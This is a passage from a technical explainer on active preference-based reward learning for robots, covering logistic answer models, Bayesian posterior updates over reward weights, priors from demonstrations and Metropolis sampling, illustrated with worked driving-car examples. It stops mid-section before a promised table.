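# Sampling reward posteriors to choose preference queries in robotics

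## How a robot learns reward weights from comparisons

Active preference-based reward learning is a method for teaching a robot what a person wants from it. The robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. After each answer, it revises its estimate of the person's preferences and picks another pair to show. Roboticists express these preferences as a reward function, a formula that gives every movement a score. The unknown part of the formula is a short list of numbers, the reward weights. The robot keeps a probability distribution over these weights, usually stored as a set of samples that it also uses to choose the next question.

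A person could also teach a robot by demonstrating a task or scoring the robot's actions, but both are difficult. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, notes that people have trouble steering seven joints at once and assigning exact numbers to robot actions. A driver can also only show a car how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, had 15 people teach a Fetch robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot did the task better after the comparisons. They did not rate the comparisons as easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the system to produce each question.

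### Trajectories, features and reward weights

A common test case is a simulated car on a highway with another car nearby. A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of braking behind a slower car. The software reduces each trajectory to a feature vector Φ(ξ), a handful of numbers that describe what matters about it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the car four features and averages each over the trajectory:

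- Lane position is exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre. It equals 1 on the centre line and falls towards 0 as the car drifts.
- Speed is (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed in the simulator's units. It equals 0 at the target speed of 1 and grows when the car goes faster or slower.
- Heading is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road.
- Distance to other cars is exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the gaps across and along the road. Despite the name, a high value means that the cars are close.

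The reward is linear: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Someone who wants the car centred, straight, at the target speed and well clear of traffic has positive weights on the lane position and heading features and negative weights on the speed and traffic features. Doubling all four weights doesn't change the ranking of trajectories, so researchers usually confine the weight vector w to the unit ball, the set of vectors no longer than 1.

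The same method applies to robot arms. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study an arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The task's four features are the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays.

A linear reward can only express trade-offs among the features it is given. When Sadigh asked each participant in a driving study ten questions, the learned weights were very similar for most of them, which Sadigh attributed to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can only move each person's estimated weights so far from it.

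### Bayes' rule for answers

A query Q is a set of trajectories, here two, from which the person picks the one they prefer. Under a linear reward, trajectory A has a higher reward than trajectory B when w · Φ(ξA) > w · Φ(ξB), or equivalently when w · φ > 0, where φ = Φ(ξA) − Φ(ξB). The comparison therefore depends on the trajectories only through their feature difference φ. The plane perpendicular to φ cuts the ball of possible weights in half, and the person's answer makes the weights in one half more likely.

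Take an invented case. In trajectory A the car brakes and stays behind a slower vehicle; in trajectory B it pulls out and overtakes. Summing each feature over ten time steps (Sadigh sums where Bıyık averages) gives:

Φ(ξA) = (9.5, 3.6, 10.0, 1.0)
Φ(ξB) = (5.5, 0.1, 9.6, 4.0)
φ = (4.0, 3.5, 0.4, −3.0)

Trajectory A holds the lane better and keeps its distance, while trajectory B holds its speed. To choose between them, the person must decide how much speed they would give up for the extra margin.

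People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the robot needs an answer model P(q | Q, w), the probability that a person with weights w gives answer q. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

P(A | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ))

A cautious driver with w = (0.4, −0.3, 0.3, −0.8) has w · φ = 1.6 − 1.05 + 0.12 + 2.4 = 3.07 and picks A with probability 0.956. An impatient driver with w = (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, −0.2) has w · φ = −2.11 and picks A with probability 0.108.

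Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into an update. If p(w) is the distribution before the answer, the posterior, the distribution after it, is:

p(w | q, Q) = P(q | Q, w) p(w) / ∫ P(q | Q, w′) p(w′) dw′

If the robot considered only those two drivers and gave each a prior probability of 0.5, answer A would raise the cautious driver's probability to 0.956 / (0.956 + 0.108), or about 0.90.

For a sequence of answers the factors multiply:

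p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × P(q₁ | Q₁, w) × … × P(qₙ | Qₙ, w)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant". The product is valid if, as Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume, each answer depends only on the current query and the person's weights. A person who gets tired or changes their mind partway through violates this assumption. The robot can still use earlier answers to choose each question. Its choice depends on those answers and not on the hidden weights, so it multiplies the product by the same factor for every w, and that factor cancels out.

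### Samples in place of a formula

With a logistic answer model, the posterior has no closed form, so no standard expression gives its normalising constant, mean or spread. After n answers, it is a product of n S-shaped curves that can't be combined into a simpler form. Each curve varies along its own feature difference, and the posterior is zero outside the ball. If people instead gave numerical scores with Gaussian noise, and the prior were also Gaussian, the posterior would stay Gaussian and the robot could store it as a mean and a covariance matrix.

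Instead of sampling, the robot could evaluate the posterior on a grid of weights. With fifty values per weight, the car's four features require 6.25 million grid points, which a computer can evaluate once but not for every candidate question. Bıyık also uses a drink-serving task with eight features, where fifty values per weight would require 39 trillion points.

Sampling avoids the grid. The robot draws M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, with more of them where the posterior is high, and treats them as equal point masses. Every integral over the posterior then becomes an average:

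∫ f(w) p(w | answers) dw ≈ (1/M) × [f(w₁) + … + f(w_M)]

Setting f(w) = w gives the average reward weights. Setting f(w) = P(A | Q, w) gives the probability that the person will answer A to a question the robot has not yet asked. With M independent draws, the standard error of that probability is at most 0.5/√M, or about 0.016 for a thousand samples, regardless of the number of features. The robot can also draw the samples without the normalising constant. A Metropolis sampler moves through the ball by accepting or rejecting random steps, and it uses only ratios of the density at two points, so the constant cancels.

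Four samples are far too few for real use but enough to show the arithmetic for the braking-or-overtaking question:

| Sample | Reward weights (lane, speed, heading, other cars) | w · φ | Probability of answer A | Importance weight after answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (0.4, −0.3, 0.3, −0.8) | 3.07 | 0.956 | 0.500 |
| w₂ | (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, −0.2) | −2.11 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| w₃ | (0.2, −0.6, 0.2, −0.5) | 0.28 | 0.570 | 0.298 |
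| w₄ | (0.1, −0.7, 0.5, −0.3) | −0.95 | 0.279 | 0.146 |

The four probabilities average 0.478, so the robot expects an almost even chance of either answer.

### The query loop

The whole procedure is a short cycle:

1. The robot draws M samples from the current posterior. Before the first answer this is the prior, often a uniform distribution over the unit ball.
2. It uses the samples to score candidate queries, for instance by how much information it expects from the answer, and keeps the query with the best score.
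3. It shows the person the two trajectories and records the choice.
4. It updates the posterior with Bayes' rule.
5. It goes back to the start, until it has asked a fixed number of questions or, in a stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues propose, until the best remaining question costs the person more than it is worth.

Methods differ in where their candidate queries come from. Sadigh builds the two trajectories in a query by numerical optimisation. In some experiments, Bıyık and colleagues search a list of 500,000 ready-made queries. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) selects samples that point in different directions, computes the best trajectory for each and scores the resulting pairs.

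The robot plans only one question ahead. Finding the best sequence of questions would mean accounting for every way the person might answer. That problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for long sequences.

The robot can implement the update step in two quite different ways. In one, it discards its samples, multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every answer so far to get the new posterior, and runs a new Markov chain on it. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each point depends only on the one before, such as the sequence a Metropolis sampler produces. Sadigh's algorithm updates this way, multiplying the density by one new factor after each answer and drawing a new set of M samples for the next round.

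In the other, the robot keeps the same samples but changes how much each one counts. It multiplies each sample's importance weight by the probability of the actual answer under that sample, then rescales the importance weights so that they add up to 1. The last column of the table shows the result after answer A. The average reward weight on closeness to other cars moves from −0.45 to −0.60, and the one on speed error from −0.63 to −0.48, so the estimate shifts towards a more cautious driver.

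Reweighting takes less computation than running a new chain. A thousand samples need a thousand evaluations of the answer model for each new answer, whereas a new chain of 10,000 steps after 20 answers needs about 200,000. But reweighting never moves the samples, and over a long series of questions a few of them end up with almost all the importance weight, a problem known as degeneracy. Both methods approximate the same posterior, and they are easy to confuse on paper because Bayes' rule for one more answer looks the same whether the software applies it to a density or to a list of samples.

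### Why the questions must be few

A demonstration shows the robot what a person does at every time step, while a comparison shows it only one choice between two options. That choice provides at most one bit of information, and provides a full bit only if the robot considers both answers equally likely and the person answers without error.

Suppose the robot starts with no idea which direction the car's four weights point in, and wants to narrow them down to within 10 degrees of a central direction. In four dimensions that cone covers about 1/892 of all directions, so the robot needs log₂ 892, or about 9.8, bits of information. Each answer to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit, so the robot would need about ten questions on average even if the questions and answers were perfect. The true number is higher because real answers are noisy and real trajectories cannot produce every feature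 difference.

People's patience limits the number of comparisons to not much more than that minimum. In the Fetch study, 15 comparisons at 45 seconds each meant over 11 minutes of waiting. It is therefore worth spending computing time to choose queries well. Sadigh tested the benefit with simulated users whose true weights were known. Actively chosen queries brought the estimate closer to those weights than queries that paired the best trajectories for two randomly drawn samples.

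Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia introduced the loop in this form in a 2017 conference paper. They scored queries by volume removal, the amount of probability that an answer is expected to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues replaced that score with information gain but kept drawing samples with a Metropolis-type sampler. The Python library APReL later packaged the sampled posterior for general use. In March 2026, Tung and colleagues still used an adaptive Metropolis algorithm because, they wrote, the distribution over weights "can have arbitrary shapes". This overstates the difficulty, since under their assumptions of a linear reward, a logistic answer model and a uniform prior on the ball, the posterior is log-concave and cannot have several separate peaks, although it has no usable formula. The same year, Merker and colleagues reported a study in which 12 people each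 answered 80 questions about the arm with the coffee cup, ten for each of two tasks under four conditions. Their software drew new samples from the posterior after every response.

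## Choosing the answer model and the prior

The designer has to choose an answer model and a prior before drawing samples, because together they determine the density to sample. Both choices affect what the robot learns, no matter how well the sampler works.

### Answer models

The logistic model introduced earlier covers both answers in one formula if I = +1 when the person picks trajectory A and I = −1 when they pick trajectory B:

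P(I | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w · φ))

The two probabilities add up to 1 for every w, and each is 0.5 when the trajectories have equal reward. When one trajectory is much worse, the probability of picking it is close to exp(−|w · φ|), so each further unit of reward difference divides that probability by about 2.7.

People sometimes can't tell two trajectories apart, and forcing a choice then produces a random answer. Bıyık and colleagues therefore test a third option, "About Equal", with a threshold δ ≥ 0 for the smallest difference the person can perceive:

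P(A | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w · φ))
P(B | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w · φ))
P(About Equal | Q, w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | Q, w) × P(B | Q, w)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting δ = 0 reduces them to the logistic model. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person who finds both trajectories equally good says so with probability 0.46 and picks each trajectory with probability 0.27. The robot also learns from this answer, because it makes weights for which w · φ is close to zero more probable. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could say that the trajectories were equally good.

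Sadigh derives the update with the logistic model but puts a simpler function, a surrogate, into the software:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w · φ))

The reason is speed. The thesis's adaptive Metropolis sampler starts at the mode of the density, its highest point, and finding the mode of a product of logistic curves takes a convex optimisation. The surrogate never exceeds 1 and equals 1 at w = 0 for every question and answer. A product of surrogates therefore always has a mode at zero, where the chain can start without any optimisation. (The thesis's pseudocode prints the sign I outside the exponential, which would make the function negative after every answer B. The formula above, from the running text, is the correct one.)

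The surrogate is not a probability model, because its values for the two answers add up to more than 1. If w · φ is positive, the value is 1 for answer A and exp(−w · φ) for answer B. If w · φ is negative, the value is exp(w · φ) for A and 1 for B. Either way the sum is 1 + exp(−|w · φ|), which reaches 2 when the person is indifferent. The table shows this for the four samples and the braking-or-overtaking question from the previous section.

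| Sample | w · φ | Logistic, A | Logistic, B | Surrogate, A | Surrogate, B | Surrogate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3.07 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 1.046 |
| w₂ | −2.11 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.121 | 1.000 | 1.121 |
| w₃ | 0.28 | 0.570 | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 1.756 |
| w₄ | −0.95 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.387 | 1.000 | 1.387 |

Dividing each surrogate value by the sum over both answers gives exactly the logistic probability. The surrogate is therefore the logistic model multiplied by 1 + exp(−|w · φ|), a factor that favours weights under which the person is nearly indifferent between the answers. After answer A, w₁ and w₃ get the same importance weight, 0.399, although a person with weights w₃ would barely prefer A. Under the logistic model, their importance weights are 0.500 and 0.298.

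The difference grows with the number of answers. Someone with w = 0 picks each answer with probability 1/2, so under the logistic model each answer halves the density at w = 0, leaving about a millionth of its starting value after 20 answers. Under the surrogate, the density there stays at the maximum. The surrogate also changes query scores such as volume removal, which rely on the two answer probabilities summing to 1. A Metropolis chain can also start at w = 0 under the logistic model, though it wastes some early steps, so the surrogate's convenience is a weak reason to accept the distortion.

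### Why the posterior has a single peak

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe their distribution over reward weights as log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, one that never falls below the straight line between two of its points. For logistic answers and a uniform prior on the unit ball, the proof is short:

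1. The log posterior is a constant, plus log p(w), minus the sum over all answers of log(1 + exp(−Iᵢ w · φᵢ)).
2. The function log(1 + exp(−x)) has the second derivative exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x))², which is always positive, so the function is convex and its negative is concave. Replacing x with Iᵢ w · φᵢ, which is linear in w, keeps it concave.
3. The log prior is constant inside the ball and −∞ outside. A straight line between two points of the ball stays inside it, so the log prior is concave too.
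4. A sum of concave functions is concave.

A density with a concave logarithm cannot have two separate peaks, because its logarithm never drops below the lower of the two peak values on the line between them. The same argument applies to the surrogate, whose logarithm is min(0, I w · φ), and to the "About Equal" answer, whose logarithm is a constant plus two concave terms.

The posterior has a single peak but can be wider in some directions than in others. After one answer, for example, the density is constant as w moves perpendicular to φ inside the ball. Sampling is still manageable because the posterior is log-concave, and Sadigh points out that polynomial-time algorithms exist for sampling such densities.

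The proof no longer holds under several reasonable changes to the model, such as allowing for more than one person. Suppose the cautious driver and the impatient driver share a car and the robot fits a single w to their pooled answers. The posterior still has one peak, but in the wrong place. If their answers to the braking question split evenly, the likelihood is highest at w · φ = 0, which describes neither driver. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) makes this objection to fitting one reward to a mixed group of demonstrators, and instead sorts the demonstrations into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. Giving each driver their own weights avoids the compromise but creates separate peaks. If the robot doesn't know who gave which answer, swapping the two weight vectors leaves the likelihood unchanged, so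 every peak where the drivers differ has a matching peak with the weights swapped. A single Markov chain may have trouble moving between the two.

A reward that is nonlinear in its unknown numbers can have the same effect. If the formula multiplies two unknown weights, as a two-layer neural network does, flipping the sign of both leaves every reward unchanged, so each peak has a mirror image. Nonlinearity in the features alone does not have this effect. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. With logistic answers and fixed settings for the process, the posterior over the function's values is still log-concave, because each answer depends on the difference between two of those values.

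Allowing for careless mistakes also breaks log-concavity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which the person follows the usual curve 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. The probability of any answer is then at least 0.05, so a single misclick can't rule out the true weights. But the logarithm of this curve flattens on the left instead of continuing to fall, so it isn't concave. Two contradictory answers can then produce two peaks, each at weights that fit one answer and make the other a mistake.

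The shape of the weight space also matters. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the weights on the unit sphere, where every vector has length 1. A sphere is not convex, so the third step of the proof fails. With two features, the sphere is a circle. If a person answers the same question once with A and once with B, the posterior peaks at the two opposite points where w · φ = 0. In the unit ball, a line of equally probable points joins them.

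### Feature scale sets the noise level

Sadigh restricts w to the unit ball because scaling w does not change which trajectory the person prefers. That reason is enough only if the person never makes a mistake. In the logistic model, doubling w makes the person more likely to pick the trajectory they prefer. The length of w therefore measures how consistent the person is, and limiting the length also limits how consistent the model allows them to be.

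If ‖w‖ ≤ 1, w · φ can't exceed ‖φ‖, so the most consistent person in the model picks the better trajectory with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−‖φ‖)). This limit is 0.998 for the braking question, where the features are summed over ten time steps and ‖φ‖ is 6.12. If the software averages the features instead, φ becomes ten times smaller and the limit falls to 0.648. The model then predicts that even the most consistent driver will pick the worse trajectory 35% of the time.

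Averaging the features instead of summing them makes the robot learn much more slowly. With averaged features, the cautious driver picks A with probability 0.576 instead of 0.956, and the impatient driver with probability 0.447 instead of 0.108. If the robot starts from even odds, answer A raises the probability that the driver is cautious to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for summed features. The robot would need nine such answers to become as confident as it was after one with summed features.

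Under a uniform prior on the ball, adding features also raises the person's expected consistency before the first query. Half of the ball's volume lies beyond a radius of 0.84 in four dimensions and beyond 0.92 in eight.

Many authors write the noise level as a separate number, the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the reward:

P(I | Q, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β I w · φ))

A person with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. The answers depend only on the product βw, so β and the length of w can't be estimated separately from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a reward function for calibration. A robot that only needs to rank trajectories doesn't need to separate the two, because the direction of βw is enough. The designer can enlarge the ball and infer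 the length of βw from the answers, which keeps the posterior log-concave.

Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in theory and in experiments that overestimation is particularly harmful, and that inferring β from the data helps to avoid it. When w is restricted to a unit ball, features on too large a scale have the same effect as an overestimated β, because both make the robot treat noisy answers as more reliable than they are. Bıyık and colleagues likewise suggest learning such a parameter together with w, partly because it makes the features easier to design.

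### Priors from demonstrations

Tung and colleagues note that knowledge of the task could replace the uniform prior. Demonstrations are one source of that knowledge. The usual way to turn a demonstration into a prior is the Boltzmann model, in which people are exponentially more likely to show trajectories with higher rewards:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · Φ(ξ′)) dξ′

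The integral Z(w) runs over every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. It has no usable formula, and because it depends on w, it does not cancel when a Metropolis sampler compares two weight vectors. For a comparison, the corresponding term is a sum over two trajectories, which the software computes exactly. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) explains that Z(w) reflects the average reward over all possible trajectories, and that a demonstration is evidence for a goal if it earns more than that average.

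Bıyık and colleagues leave out Z(w) and multiply the uniform prior by exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) for each demonstration. The braking example shows how this can lead to a wrong inference. Suppose a driver demonstrates trajectory B, the overtaking manoeuvre, with Φ(ξB) = (5.5, 0.1, 9.6, 4.0), and the robot considers only the cautious and the impatient driver, with equal prior probabilities and β = 1. Trajectory B has a reward of 1.85 under the cautious weights and 0.62 under the impatient ones, so without Z(w) the robot assigns a probability of 0.77 to the driver being cautious.

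A cautious driver would have braked, since trajectory A has a reward of 4.92 under the cautious weights. If A and B are the only options, Z(w) is a sum of two terms, and the cautious driver demonstrates B with probability 0.044, compared with 0.892 for the impatient driver. After a demonstration of B, the probability that the driver is cautious is 0.05.

Without Z(w), the density always increases in the direction of the demonstrated features. The driving features are normally all positive, so almost any demonstration would suggest that the driver likes going at the wrong speed and being close to other cars. Adding a constant to a feature would also change the result, even though it doesn't change which trajectory anyone prefers. Comparisons avoid both problems because the constant cancels in φ.

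In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) work out when it is safe to drop the normalizer Z(w). For linear rewards and weight vectors of length 1, they require the feature vectors of all possible trajectories to form a sphere centred at zero. A uniformly filled ball would also work, because the feature vectors only need to be spread equally in all directions. Real features rarely meet either condition. If w can lie anywhere in the unit ball, even a perfect sphere of feature vectors isn't enough, because Z(w) grows with the length of w.

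The prior can still be useful when Z(w) is dropped. Bıyık and colleagues mostly set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, which keeps their influence weak. In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with the Fetch arm. With the Fetch arm, three demonstrations gave better results than none but worse results than one, a drop they attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with that arm. Dropping Z(w) may also have contributed, since the resulting error grows with each demonstration, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

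Some robots approximate Z(w), either by averaging over randomly chosen trajectories or by using only the highest reward. Hoegerman and Losey found averaging more accurate for noisy demonstrators and the maximum more accurate for consistent ones. Their own remedy, double Metropolis–Hastings, avoids computing Z(w) by running one Markov chain inside another. For a single demonstration ξ, each step works as follows:

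1. Propose new weights w′ near the current weights w.
2. Run a second Metropolis chain over trajectories, starting from the demonstration and using w′ as the reward weights. Its last trajectory, ξ′, is roughly what a person with weights w′ might have demonstrated.
3. Accept w′ with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(w′) / p(w)] × exp(β (w′ − w) · [Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)]).

The simulated trajectory introduces Z(w) and Z(w′) a second time, each on the opposite side of the fraction from where it first appeared, so both cancel. This leaves another feature difference, between the real demonstration and the simulated one.

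The method is still approximate. Park and Haran (2017), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, explain that the cancellation is exact only if ξ′ is an exact draw from the Boltzmann distribution for w′, which an inner chain of finite length can't provide. They recommend rerunning with a longer inner chain to see whether the results change. With several demonstrations, Hoegerman and Losey's version would be inexact even with a perfect inner chain. The posterior for K demonstrations contains Z(w) K times, so exact cancellation requires K independent simulated trajectories, but their pseudocode draws one and counts it K times.

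Double Metropolis–Hastings nevertheless performed best in the researchers' tests. They simulated 100 people in each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), with three demonstrations per person and two reward features per task. Ignoring Z(w) gave the largest errors throughout, and double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest. Ten people then corrected a real robot arm by hand to teach it rewards that the researchers had specified. Double Metropolis–Hastings again had the lowest error when the robot took into account that each correction builds on the one before. In a small example, it took 20% longer than the averaging and maximum methods for the same number of steps.

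### Correcting the prior feature by feature

Calculating Z(w) exactly doesn't help if the demonstrator paid no attention to a feature that matters. A person concentrating on keeping a coffee cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances without meaning to express a preference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. If the coefficient for laptop distance is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about its weight, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it.

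Their method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variances from simulated robots that either optimise or ignore that feature, and picks the features that the person probably neglected. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task. In the original version, the robot then names the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations.

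In the follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to build a prior for comparisons. They draw samples from the demonstration posterior with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, fit a Gaussian distribution to them and edit it according to how well the demonstrations taught each feature:

| Feature | Mean of its weight | Precision (inverse variance) |
|---|---|---|
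| Well taught | Kept from the fitted Gaussian | Kept from the fitted Gaussian |
| Relevant but neglected | 0 | 0, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near zero |

The precision for an irrelevant feature is the median precision of the well-taught features multiplied by the fraction of ten language-model votes for "irrelevant". Most of the remaining uncertainty is then in the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about them without being told to.

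The researchers tested the prior in simulation on the coffee-cup task and a task in which the arm carries a utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of the relevant features, giving 20 combinations in all. The score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest. The standard method, used for comparison, combines the unedited demonstration likelihood with a uniform prior on the ball. On average, the edited prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

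The Gaussian summary, which keeps only the mean and covariance of the posterior samples, did worse on its own than the standard method, so the gain comes from the edits. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less than the full method, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few queries and then made the results worse. As the answers increased the weight on that feature, the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 forced the well-taught weights to shrink, and the questions provided no information to restore them.

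In the 12-person study with the coffee cup, the edited prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it most. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the prior had no effect on workload. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions. Some liked knowing what to look for, while others wanted to balance all the features themselves.

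The study shows that the prior works with real people's answers when the robot has the correct list of neglected features. The researchers gave the robot that list, told participants which objectives to pursue, and simulated the initial demonstrations. In practice, the robot has to infer the list. When it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one in simulation, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse estimate. The estimate stayed worse until the answers made up for the discarded evidence.

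## Drawing reward weights with Metropolis and other Markov chain samplers

To score questions, the robot needs samples from the posterior, and robotics researchers usually draw them with a Metropolis sampler.

### Random-walk Metropolis

For logistic answers and a uniform prior on the unit ball, the log posterior after t answers is, up to a constant:

ℓ(w) = −[log(1 + exp(−I₁ w · φ₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−Iₜ w · φₜ))] if ‖w‖ ≤ 1
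ℓ(w) = −∞ if ‖w‖ > 1

The random-walk Metropolis algorithm uses this function as follows:

1. Choose starting weights w inside the ball and compute ℓ(w).
2. Propose w′ = w + e, where each component of e is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the step size.
3. If ‖w′‖ > 1, reject the proposal, stay at w and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, compute ℓ(w′) and draw a random number u between 0 and 1. Move to w′ if log u < ℓ(w′) − ℓ(w), and stay at w if not.
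5. Record the current point, even if it is the same as the last one.
6. Return to step 2 until the chain is long enough.

Step 4 accepts every move to a higher density. It accepts a move to a lower density with probability equal to the new density divided by the current one.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose only speed error and closeness to other cars matter, and a driver has answered two questions. In the first, they preferred braking to overtaking, which gives φ₁ = (3.5, −3.0). In the second, they preferred a trajectory that holds its speed better but passes slightly closer to another car, which gives φ₂ = (−3.0, 1.0). The chain is at (−0.3, −0.6), and the sampler proposes (0.1, −0.5).

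| Point | w · φ₁ | w · φ₂ | Probability of first answer | Probability of second answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (−0.3, −0.6) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.679 | 0.574 | 0.390 |
| Proposed (0.1, −0.5) | 1.85 | −0.80 | 0.864 | 0.310 | 0.268 |

The proposed weights fit the first answer better and the second one worse. The ratio of the products is 0.687, so the sampler accepts the move with that probability. The chain moves if u = 0.42, but if u = 0.81 it stays and the sampler records (−0.3, −0.6) a second time. A proposal of (−0.5, −0.9) would fit both answers better than the current point, but its length is 1.03, so the sampler rejects it without calculating how well it fits the answers.

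The rule works because, once the chain's position follows the posterior, a move from w to w′ is as likely as a move from w′ to w. The Gaussian proposes both steps with equal probability density, and the density at w times the acceptance probability is p(w) × min(1, p(w′)/p(w)) = min(p(w), p(w′)), which stays the same when w and w′ are swapped. The chain's position therefore still follows the posterior after another step.

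When a proposed step lands outside the ball, the sampler must count the rejection as an iteration. Redrawing the step until it lands inside makes the chain sample the wrong distribution, namely the posterior multiplied by the probability that a step from w stays in the ball. That probability is about one half near the surface, so the chain visits that region about half as often as it should. The error is serious in four dimensions, where much of the ball's volume lies near the surface.

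### Burn-in, thinning and warm starts

The early points of a chain depend on where it started. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) notes that a chain may need several iterations to reach a region of high density. The usual remedy is to discard the first B points, a step called burn-in.

Later points are still correlated with their neighbours, because each is one small step from the last or a copy of it. The chain ESS (effective sample size) measures the loss. If ρⱼ is the correlation between points j steps apart, then N points are worth:

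chain ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Suppose neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step. The formula then simplifies to N × 0.05/1.95, so 10,000 points are equivalent to about 256 independent draws.

Thinning means keeping only every k-th point. With k = 10, the correlation between neighbours in the example drops to 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the 1,000 remaining points carry as much information as 251 independent draws. Thinning therefore discards 90% of the points but only 2% of the information. This reduces computation in the next stage, where the robot evaluates every sample for every candidate question, but it doesn't improve the estimate.

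*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) uses both devices and runs a new chain in every round. In step 2, its sampler draws each candidate uniformly from the whole space of weights instead of taking a small step like the sampler above. This needs no step size and works well while the posterior is wide. But once the answers have narrowed four driving weights to within 10 degrees of one direction, very few candidates fall within that range, and the sampler rejects almost all the others.

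The same method starts each chain at the previous round's estimate. This warm start shortens the burn-in because a single answer can change the posterior only by a limited amount. If both answers to a question were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by P(q | Q, w) / 0.5, which is at most 2. The old and new posteriors therefore share at least half of their probability, so a sample from the old one is a reasonable starting point for the new chain. Choosing among old samples with probability proportional to P(q | Q, w) is better still, because the chosen sample is then approximately a draw from the new posterior.

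Sadigh's chain starts at the mode instead, but the mode isn't a typical sample. The surrogate's mode is at zero, and only a sixteenth of the volume of a four-dimensional unit ball lies within 0.5 of it, so the chain still needs some burn-in to spread out.

### Why a fixed step size fails

The step size trades off how often the sampler accepts a proposal against how far the chain then moves. In Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas's example with a one-dimensional Gaussian target of variance 1, the chain explores the target well with a proposal variance of 2.4 and poorly with 0.024, while a variance of 240 leads to many rejections.

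For a Gaussian target with standard deviation σ in each of d directions, the acceptance rate is exactly the probability that a Student t variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds s√d / (2σ) in absolute value. In the textbook's example, this gives acceptance rates of 58% for the good proposal, 95% for the small one and 8% for the large one. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that a sampler is good, because a chain that hardly moves also has a high rate.

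In preference learning, the right step size changes during the session because each answer narrows the posterior. An answer adds P(1 − P) φφᵀ to the curvature of the log posterior, where P is the probability of answer A. Suppose the feature differences are 6 units long, about as long as in the braking question, and point equally in all four directions, and P(1 − P) averages 0.2. After t answers, the curvature in each direction is 0.2 × 36/4 × t = 1.8t, and the posterior's standard deviation is roughly 1/√(1.8t). The table shows what happens to a step size of 0.2, which suits the posterior after 20 answers.

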